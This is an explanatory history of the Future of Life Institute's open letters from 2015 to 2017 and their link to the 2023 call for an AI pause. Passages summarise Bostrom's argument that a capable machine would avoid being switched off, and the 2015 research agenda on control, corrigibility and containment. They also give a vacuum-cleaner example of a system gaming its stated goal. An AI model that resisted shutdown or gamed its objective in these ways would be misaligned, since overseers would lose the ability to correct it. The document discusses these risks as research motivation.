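# The Future of Life Institute's open letters of 2015 to 2017 and their part in the 2023 call for an AI pause

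## The Future of Life Institute and the open letter before 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit organisation that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Many people know it mainly for its open letters. In January 2015 it published the research-priorities letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. In July 2015 it published the weapons letter, which called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. In January 2017 it released the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for AI named after the Californian conference centre where researchers agreed on them. Thousands of people signed each document.

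In March 2023 the Institute published another open letter, asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, about two weeks earlier. This pause letter set off a worldwide argument, and the three earlier documents may be one reason people listened. Judging whether they were requires knowing something about what the Institute was in 2014 and what AI researchers then thought of people who warned about AI.

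### A volunteer group with a famous board

Five people founded the Institute in the spring of 2014. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists them as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark of MIT, Viktoriya Krakovna of Harvard, Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, Tegmark was a cosmologist, Aguirre was a physicist, and Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark were graduate students. None of the five was a senior figure in AI. Wikipedia dates the founding to March, while the Institute's *Our history* gives May, the month of the launch event.

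That event took place at MIT on the evening of 24 May. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists a broad programme that covered synthetic biology, personal genetics, automation and the economy, and "near-term AI and autonomous weapons", which was the topic of the Nobel physicist Frank Wilczek. The actor Alan Alda chaired the event. A week later the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, an allied group at Cambridge University that Tallinn had also co-founded, announced the new institute in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) The announcement included the founders' mission, which was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future. The mission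 did not mention petitions or regulation.

Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna did the Future of Life Institute's work at first, according to its *About us*. Its public activity for the rest of 2014 was mostly a question-and-answer session with Tegmark on Reddit in August, followed by evening lectures at Harvard. In January 2015, before the Institute had a larger staff and budget, The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) still described it as "volunteer-run".

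The Institute's scientific advisory board had famous members. The Register's reporter named the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and the actor Morgan Freeman. Gizmodo also mentioned Hawking and Musk, along with the astronomer Martin Rees, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. None of the six was an AI researcher. The board did include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Francesca Rossi, president of the field's main international conference, joined around the time of the first letter, as *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) announced. But the members who could attract press coverage were mostly not people whom machine-learning researchers would defer to on their own subject.

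### What AI researchers made of the warnings

The field's closest thing to an official view dated from 2009. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, chosen partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

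The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described panelists who were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. They also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and one subgroup suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs noted that the biologists in 1975 had met during a moratorium on a fast-moving technique, whereas AI scientists openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

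Yet the panelists agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, so as to "minimize unexpected outcomes". The Institute requested something close to this in its 2015 research-priorities letter. Eight of the 25 participants, including both chairs, are among the prominent signatories whom the Institute chose to list at the head of the letter. Signing did not require them to give up anything in the 2009 report, so it need not mean that they had changed their minds.

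*Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides by Selman, one of the chairs, gives better evidence of a shift. Selman recalled that in 2009 the general feeling was that the subject needed careful study but not urgent action. Warnings came from outside AI, and researchers found them "too alarmist". About five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. For decades researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that assumed sights and sounds would be supplied by something else. Neural networks, with far more data and computing power than in the 1980s, now supplied them, so the older methods could be put to use. Selman saw no consensus about what to do next. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but were unlikely to agree on limits to the underlying technology, and he found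 it more promising to design safeguards into AI systems. The Institute's two letters of 2015 took up both the weapons ban and the safeguards.

Warnings were also growing outside the field. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek prompted by a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. They wrote that dismissing the idea as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history" (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). In an April version, which Wei quoted in the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, they argued that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would not just reply "call us when you get here" and leave the lights on, but that this was roughly how it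 was treating AI. The four complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few small non-profit institutes. They named four, including the Future of Life Institute, which had not yet held its launch event. Tegmark had co-founded it and the other three sat on its advisory board by 2017 at the latest, so the article was also an early advertisement for the institute. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists, so the byline, Russell apart, would have done little to change the mind of a researcher who believed that the alarm came from outside AI.

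Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. In it, he argued that a machine far better than people at almost every intellectual task could gain decisive power over them. He warned against assuming that such a machine would share human values, since high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. He also argued that nearly any goal would give the machine a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He concluded that people would have to solve the problem of control before they built the machine, since they might not get a second attempt. In September the Future of Life Institute held a lecture by Bostrom on the book at Harvard.

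The debate was awkward for a working scientist to join. According to The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, it took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and both sides were caricatured. Headlines such as Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* made it more awkward, and The Register gave even the sober research-priorities letter the subheading "Don't enslave us".

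It is hard to say how many researchers kept quiet for this reason. In *2015*, the Institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety" before the Institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. AI safety here means research on making AI systems do what people intend and not cause serious harm. Conn had an obvious interest in crediting the Institute with drawing the field's attention to safety. Selman, who had less of an interest in doing so, remembered something similar, but he attributed much of the change to technical progress and said it was under way before anyone signed a letter.

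### The open letter as a remedy

The number of signatures on an open letter is weak evidence that many people hold its view, because signing takes little effort and nobody counts the people who declined. The names also matter, because readers who cannot judge the argument can often judge the signers, and they trust the text more when people they already trust have signed it. This is presumably why the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) opens its list of signers with Russell, the sitting president of AAAI and the two chairs of the 2009 panel, and puts Musk and Hawking much further down.

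A letter can also change what people who have not signed it feel able to say. Suppose many researchers privately worry about AI, but each believes the others would find the worry silly. Each has a reason to keep quiet, and the silence confirms everyone's belief. A public list of respected colleagues can correct that belief, because everyone can see the names and knows that everyone else can see them too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. The Center for AI Safety gave this as one aim of its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on AI and human extinction that many researchers signed in May 2023. The Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement would "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

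An organiser who wants more people to sign an open letter has to demand less in it, and those who sign a vague letter may agree on little else.

The best-known precedent is the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which grew out of the fears of the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about nuclear weapons. Only eleven people signed it, but ten of them were or became Nobel laureates. Vignard (2018) recounts in *Manifestos and open letters* that the signers rested their case on expertise. They said they had found no sign that experts' views on the danger depended on their politics, only on how much they knew, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". In the middle of the Cold War, this was a claim to be impartial between the two sides.

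The manifesto attracted wide attention and led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists and people with experience of government and the military could talk in depth. Pugwash received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Vignard, a disarmament specialist, nevertheless adds that many would call the manifesto's effect on disarmament limited. She was writing about the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, an issue the Institute also works on. She complained that scientists signed warnings from afar but few attended the meetings, which were open to observers. Governments could then dismiss the warnings as advocacy. If she is right, it matters whether each of the Institute's letters led to something like Pugwash.

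The Institute itself drew on the nuclear precedents. The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that announced the pause letter (Akhil, 2023) included an item on the present-day relevance of the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists from the US atomic bomb project urged their government in 1945 not to use the weapon on Japan without warning.

### When a method becomes a repertoire

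The American sociologist Charles Tilly, who spent years cataloguing protests in British and French history, noticed that protesters use only a few of the many methods open to them. Eighteenth-century villagers seized grain or tore down toll gates, and their grandchildren held public meetings, marched and petitioned Parliament. Tilly called such a limited set of methods a repertoire. People learn it by using it, choose from it when they have a demand, and change it mostly in small ways.

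An organisation does not have a repertoire in this sense just because it has published two letters. The evidence would be stronger if its staff chose letters when they had other methods available, kept what had worked and changed what had not, and relied on earlier letters in later ones. The idea would be weaker if outsiders wrote the letters and the Institute only hosted them on its website, since the habit would then be theirs. It would also be weaker if every advocacy group of the period published open letters, since the practice would not be particular to the Institute.

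The Future of Life Institute used open letters repeatedly. Its *FLI Open Letters* lists more than a dozen letters and pledges from 2015 to early 2024, on subjects as different as AI research and nuclear escalation in Ukraine. Letters were one of several methods it used over those years, along with grants, short films, a podcast and an annual award. Its staff also saw the early documents as a series. The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called the 2015 letters "just one step along the path" and presented the Asilomar Principles as the next. In 2023 the Institute quoted those Principles in the second sentence of the pause letter.

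On its page for the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the Future of Life Institute names the AI professor Toby Walsh as the press contact and takes credit only for hosting the letter, checking signatures and managing the list.

### The four documents

The dates on the Institute's web pages do not reliably show when the letters came out. The research-priorities letter is dated 28 October 2015, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced its text on 11 January that year. Musk tweeted a link to the letter the same day, according to Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015). The weapons letter's page is dated 9 February 2016, with a note below giving 28 July 2015 as the date of the announcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is dated 11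 August 2017, more than six months after Cuthbertson's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (2017) described the Principles' publication on 30 January. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, and the press had it by 29 March, when Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) covered it.

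Signature totals also change. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, according to a PDF copy from the Future of Life Institute, and has gained more since. The totals below all come from one copy of the Institute's list of letters and include everyone who signed, whether or not they worked on AI. The Institute said outright who should act only in the pause letter, so the addressees of the other three are inferred from what they request.

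| Document | Release date | Addressee | Request | Signatures, read 30 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | None named; in effect AI researchers and their funders | More research to make AI systems robust and beneficial | 11,251 |
| Weapons letter | 28 July 2015 | None named; in effect governments | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | 34,378 |
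| Asilomar Principles | 30 January 2017 | None named; in effect AI researchers, developers and policy-makers | Adherence to 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues | 5,720 |
| Pause letter | Public by 29 March 2023 (page dated 22 March) | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 |

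## The research-priorities letter of January 2015

### Four days in San Juan

The Institute's founders recruited established AI researchers to help organise their first conference. The Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, nine of them from AI research or the AI industry. The nine included Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company Google had bought in January 2014. Tallinn funded the meeting, with support from the Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

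About 80 people, by Conn's count, met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Institute invited no journalists and applied Chatham House rules so that people would speak candidly. Here the rules meant that nobody could pass on another participant's words without permission. The robotics site Robohub (2015) remarked that some would call the conference "secretive", and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that the organisers would not provide a complete list of attendees. The Institute later published the programme, a group photograph with names, and many of the slides.

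Economists spoke on Saturday afternoon, and lawyers and ethicists on Monday morning. On Sunday morning, AI researchers discussed how and when people might create human-level AI. That afternoon's session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panel included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studied how to control superintelligent machines.

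People close to the conference gave different impressions of how far off such machines were. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for the website Edge, that most of the AI researchers present put the odds of human-level AI within their lifetimes above 50%. An account that the Cambridge research centre CRASSH published that week described it as decades away, "or possibly even centuries". Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0*, in a passage that the study guide SuperSummary quotes, that he wanted to shift the conversation "from worrying to working" and get people to agree on research projects they could start right away. He did not need them to agree on a date for that.

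The letter recorded that agreement. A participant's note on the website of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) at Oxford describes it as "circulated at the conference", and Conn wrote that by the end "essentially everyone had signed". The organisers had chosen the guests, which makes this near-unanimity less impressive. Some guests had also helped to shape the agenda. Nate Soares, then MIRI's incoming director, recalled that MIRI compiled its own technical agenda in preparation for the meeting.

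The Institute published the letter on Sunday 11 January, when *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on the website. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers among the signers. The first fifteen names include three leading researchers on neural networks: Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton of Google and the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. None of the three is in the conference photograph, so the Institute had apparently won over some of the field's best-known people who had not attended the conference. Some of these early signers signed again in 2023.

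### What the signers asked for

The letter has four paragraphs. In the first, the signers say that AI research had concentrated for 20 years on building intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, and that this had led to successes in speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. In the second, they say that once a technique is commercially useful, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment and so more improvement. They also suggest that AI might help to end disease and poverty. In the third, they recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the fourth, they repeat that such research is important and that people can begin it now.

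The letter's only mention of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls", which the signers do not explain. They do not mention extinction, superintelligence, weapons or unemployment, and they do not ask anyone to stop or slow down. A company could endorse the whole letter without changing its plans. DeepMind's founders signed it, as did Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. The AI institute at the University of Georgia called the letter "rather modest" in the university's *Newsletter 2015* (2015).

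The signers wanted AI to broaden as an academic discipline. They observed that the field had mostly worked on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and that studying how to make AI benefit society would significantly expand it. They wanted AI research to include part of the work of deciding what the technology is for, which many engineers consider someone else's job.

Even one of the letter's signatories, Cecilia Tilli of the Future of Humanity Institute, read more into it than it contained. She wrote in Slate that one of the letter's claims was that AI researchers aimed to build systems that perform "at (or above) human level". The letter describes their work only as building systems that perceive and act. Tilli may have been thinking of the longer document that came with it.

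### The research document

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute drafted this document, which the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter. They thanked 17 people by name for feedback, including Hassabis of DeepMind, Horvitz, Selman and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser. Nearly all of the letter's text also appears in the document's opening section, so the two must have had some of the same authors. According to *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015), Selman and Carla Gomes, another Cornell computer scientist, helped write the letter.

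The document begins with economics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked which jobs machines would take over first, whether automation would concentrate income among fewer people, and what governments could do for people who lost work, such as offering retraining or a basic income. They also asked whether GDP per head would still be a good measure of welfare in a heavily automated economy.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" next turns to law and ethics. It says that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on US roads each year, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". On weapons, it asks whether autonomous systems could comply with humanitarian law and, if a ban was the right answer, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to enforce it. The paper did not take a side, but six months later the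 Institute hosted a letter that called for a ban.

Most of the document is about computer science. It divides the problem of making AI do what people want into four parts, and discusses each part first for near-future systems and then for much more capable ones.

Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, which answers the question "Did I build the system right?" Programmers had already proved this mathematically for seL4, the core of an operating system. It is harder to prove for a robot that learns, because its designers know only part of the environment it will act in. In the long term, a system might also rewrite itself. It would need to check that its successor was safe before switching to it, but because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that an equally powerful one is sound.

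**Validity** concerns whether the specification was right. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the theorem is true, the system can cause harm because φ is false in practice or because ψ is not what people wanted. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" took an example of the second kind from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Its designers should have specified a clean floor. Getting ψ right could be extremely hard for a powerful system that acts in many areas of life. Nobody could turn even a country's laws into a precise goal for a machine, because lawmakers assume that people will apply them with some flexibility.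 The paper suggested having machines infer what people want from how they behave, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

**Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. For the near term, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* proposes research that includes using AI to detect intrusions into computer networks. For the long term, it also considers attacks by the AI system itself, and proposes work on "containers" that could hold a system whose behaviour people do not yet trust.

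**Control** is what people need when the other three have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" An everyday case is an automated car returning control to its driver. The long-term case is Bostrom's machine that avoids being switched off because it could not complete its task if it were off. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" recommended research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being shut down or changed.

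"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, justified spending money on the long-term questions on the grounds that the chance of human-level AI arriving in the foreseeable future was not negligible. It did not claim that such AI was near. It noted that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine", and it compared a modest amount of safety research to home insurance, which people buy although a fire is unlikely. I think the analogy is a bit generous to research, since a research programme may fail, whereas an insurer pays out after a fire.

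The passage on superintelligence comes last and consists largely of quotations. It begins with the doubts of the 2009 AAAI panel, then quotes Stanford University's One-Hundred Year Study of AI, in which Horvitz asked whether people could one day lose control of superintelligent machines that "would threaten humanity". Sceptics would have found little to object to, since the passage presents the panel's doubts first.

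### Signing for different reasons

Two people who had worked on the documents described their purpose very differently. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria about superintelligence and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Selman said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and thought it a subject for "a few people" to study. In the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), Dewey was excited that the research Bostrom's institute had been "pushing for so hard" was gaining acceptance among AI researchers.

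Both could be right, because the research document included what each of them wanted. Selman's mortgage software and Dewey's superintelligence pose the same problem of validity, which is how to stop a system from reaching its goal in a way nobody intended. Someone who cared only about the first case, or mostly about the second, could support the whole programme without giving up much.

The signers agreed on little else. They included Yudkowsky and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni and Russell, both among the first fifteen signers, later argued in public about whether superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, a question the letter had avoided. Etzioni's article, "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", cited a survey of AI researchers as evidence against Bostrom. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*,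 a reply in MIT Technology Review that Russell co-wrote, accused Etzioni of missing Bostrom's actual argument.

The Institute preferred to stress what people had in common. *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (Galef, 2015) reports that all three emphasised how much agreement there was when they appeared on the radio programme in April 2015. Horvitz called the reported disagreements overblown. He was probably right about whether to fund the research. But the letter cannot show how many of its signers thought AI might be catastrophic, and anyone who later cited it as a warning from the experts was reading something into it.

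### Headlines about a robot uprising

Journalists misreported the letter almost at once. On 12 January the technology site CNET published *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Statt opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" and wrote that the signers had pledged to keep AI from growing beyond human control, though they had made no such pledge. Tegmark complained that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic".

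Popular Science's reporter was angrier still, accusing CNET and the BBC of covering the letter without interviewing anyone who had worked on it and using old remarks by Musk and Hawking as context. Krakovna told the magazine that the Institute had wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people", and was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

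But the Institute was partly responsible for this coverage. It had put Musk and Hawking on its advisory board and shown their names on the letter, and reporters were likely to write about them. It also listed CNET and the BBC as "sample media coverage" in its own announcement, without complaint.

On 15 January, Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the Institute for AI safety research, and warned in a video of outcomes from which human civilisation might not recover. The Popular Science reporter added an update to the article, conceding that it had underplayed the Institute's interest in superintelligence. Other outlets ran playful headlines, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*. Musk's support brought the Institute money and attention,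 but it also made a careful letter look like the work of an alarmed billionaire, and his name would cause more distrust in 2023.

Nearly 7,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute letter by the time AAAI's AI Magazine reprinted it in the winter 2015 issue. About three-fifths of the 11,251 signatures it had by May 2026 therefore date from 2015. The magazine's editor noted that the signers included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists, so the first hundred or so names are a much better guide to opinion within AI than the full list.

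Sceptical researchers mostly objected to the fear of superintelligence, not to the letter. Selman argued that in many problems the number of possibilities grows exponentially, so even vast computing resources bring little progress. People who expected a machine to improve itself explosively were, in his view, wrongly assuming that ability would rise in step with computing power. He said researchers with 20 or 30 years in the field understood this better than newcomers did. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", as The New Yorker reported in November 2015, and another leading researcher compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a technology commentator and researcher at Microsoft, told the magazine that the argument was "really about religion".

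Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) excerpted a critique of Bostrom in which Edward Moore Geist called superintelligence "a problem that probably does not exist". Yet Geist agreed that it was time to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously. The letter's signers had said something similar, which suggests that the Institute had judged correctly how much it could ask for.

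### Seven million dollars for 37 teams

Musk presented the gift as a response to the letter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his statement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". But Conn wrote that Musk had announced the donation at the end of the San Juan conference, about a week before the public saw the letter. The published letter therefore cannot have prompted the gift, although the draft and the other people at the conference may have.

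The Future of Life Institute opened applications on 22 January and received nearly 300. By early April, according to its newsletter, its reviewers had invited about a quarter of the applicants to the next stage. A panel chose the winners in late June, and on 1 July the Institute announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million, as Fortune (2015) reported.

About $6 million of this came from Musk. The remaining $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, which had decided that the Institute would otherwise have to turn down good proposals. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy review the proposals. Its money also let the Institute fund some of the best projects, which would last only one or two years. Musk had required the Institute to spend $2 million in each of three years, and without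 the extra money it could not have paid for these shorter projects and still used up its budget for the later years.

The grants followed the research document fairly closely. Three teams, including groups at Berkeley and Oxford, would develop ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions. Heather Roff would study how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control", and Michael Webb of Stanford would study the economic effects of AI. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a grant of £1 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most of the other awards must have been small, since the average across all 37 was about $190,000.

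Several of the winners had helped create the programme. Russell drafted the research document, was the first to sign the letter and led one of the successful projects. Roff had commented on the document. The Cambridge centre had helped organise the conference, and MIRI, whose papers the document cites repeatedly, received a grant for work by its researcher Benja Fallenstein. Such overlaps would have been hard to avoid in a field this small, and Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the panel's meeting, thought the panel had chosen on quality. Still, researchers give up little by signing a call for more research in their own area, which is another reason to be cautious about what their signatures prove.

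Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of the grant process, which the Institute's staff reviewed first. The applicants and the panel impressed Open Philanthropy, but it had found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the Institute had led it to expect, and it thought an all-volunteer organisation somewhat risky. The Institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some applicants considered withdrawing because so small a sum hardly justified the work of applying. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had changed researchers' minds about AI but was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the advice to request less was partly why. It also saw some risk that public attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, though it expected the grants to reduce that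 risk on balance.

It is hard to say what the research achieved. The teams had to report to the Institute once a year, and Open Philanthropy intended to follow their publications. But it warned that it did not expect to be able to judge the projects' success with confidence, because the main benefit would be the long-term growth of the field. Conn's review of 2015 mentions dinners where grant winners met other machine-learning researchers, but no findings from the projects, which would have been early only six months after the awards.

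There is better evidence that the conference, the letter and the money together made AI safety a more normal subject for academics. Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first set of grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on it. Later in January, Russell spoke about the long-term future of AI to about 500 people at AAAI's annual conference. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) called the San Juan meeting "the turning point". MIRI had received one of the grants and so had reason to view the meeting favourably, but it had also spent years trying to interest these same researchers and was well placed to notice when they became interested.

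In 2015 Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist who had sat on the San Juan conference's organising committee, led a group of economists and business leaders who published their own open letter on AI and the economy. According to Conn, the conference and its letter had inspired them. Unlike the research-priorities letter, theirs included specific policy proposals.

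## The autonomous-weapons letter of July 2015

The research document of January 2015 left open whether governments should ban autonomous weapons. Russell, one of its three drafters, had been thinking about the question since February 2013, when Human Rights Watch, which investigates atrocities, emailed to ask for his support for a new campaign against "killer robots". In his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalls that he was puzzled at first. He replied that computer scientists could perhaps start with a professional code against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

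In April 2015 Russell spoke in Geneva to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They had begun discussing autonomous weapons the year before. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked his presentation, but the Americans and British did not. Russell and other AI researchers who wanted a treaty decided they would need "more than PowerPoint presentations", and the weapons letter was their next attempt.

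### Two professors and a host

Walsh, who taught AI at the University of New South Wales, and Russell announced the letter on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. The press already had the letter, and on 27 July Prupis (2015) reported on the news site Common Dreams that more than 1,000 science and technology experts were calling for a ban.

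Officially, the Institute only hosted the letter and managed the signatures, but Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the Institute had "helped organize" it. Russell later said he had initiated the petition, and Walsh said he had helped to instigate it. The idea therefore seems to have come mainly from the two professors, which makes the weapons letter weaker evidence of the Institute's own habits than the January letter. But Russell sat on the Institute's advisory board, and Tegmark joined Russell and Walsh in answering critics, which he would not have needed to do if he had only run the website.

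Tegmark told the magazine Motherboard that the people speaking up were "the AI experts who are building the technology". Having two AI professors at the press conference, rather than a cosmologist, also made that claim easier to believe.

Anyone could add a name on the Institute's website, so someone had to check the entries. In an explanation displayed in 2025, the Future of Life Institute said every published signature went through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It called a signature "verified" only if it had also been in direct contact with the signer or the signer had publicly declared support online. The volunteers of 2015 may have done less, since the Institute may have written this explanation after false signatures embarrassed it in 2023. Such checks can show that a signer exists and meant to sign. They are less useful for deciding who is an AI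 researcher, a distinction the Institute made when it sorted the signers into "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers".

The list of signers grew quickly. Tegmark counted over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others just after the launch. A copy of the letter in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* has 2,274 researchers among 15,178 signers. Stop Killer Robots (2015), the campaign against these weapons, reproduced the letter with 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other endorsers. That count is undated but must be from before 15 January 2016, when the campaign's count was 3,037 researchers. Russell's essay gives 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. AI and robotics researchers made up between 13% and 15% of the signers throughout.

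The researchers who signed included many leaders of the field. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), at least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations signed, as did DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and 21 of its staff. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* says editors of the main journals and researchers from Facebook and IBM also signed. Reporters gave more attention to Musk, Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* described the signers as led by Hawking and "noted AI doomsayer Elon Musk", and did not mention Russell or Walsh as leaders.

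### From a quadcopter to a ban

The letter is only four paragraphs long, but it contains a complete argument, unlike the January letter.

The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is a small, armed four-rotor drone that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans make all the targeting decisions for them. Russell compares this sort of autonomy to that of a chess program. People write and start the program, but it chooses the moves, in positions that nobody has seen before. A weapon can be autonomous in this sense without being conscious, malicious or especially clever.

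The signers then say that such weapons are feasible "within years, not decades". This claim was bolder in 2015 than it may look now, because Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that it could take 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics, however, told him "18 months, tops". Russell reasoned that all the parts already existed. Quadcopters could fly through narrow windows in formation, the software in self-driving cars could track pedestrians, and programs that played video games could make tactical decisions. In one respect, a weapon was easier to build than a self-driving car, since an army could accept one that worked 80% of the time and send three of them.

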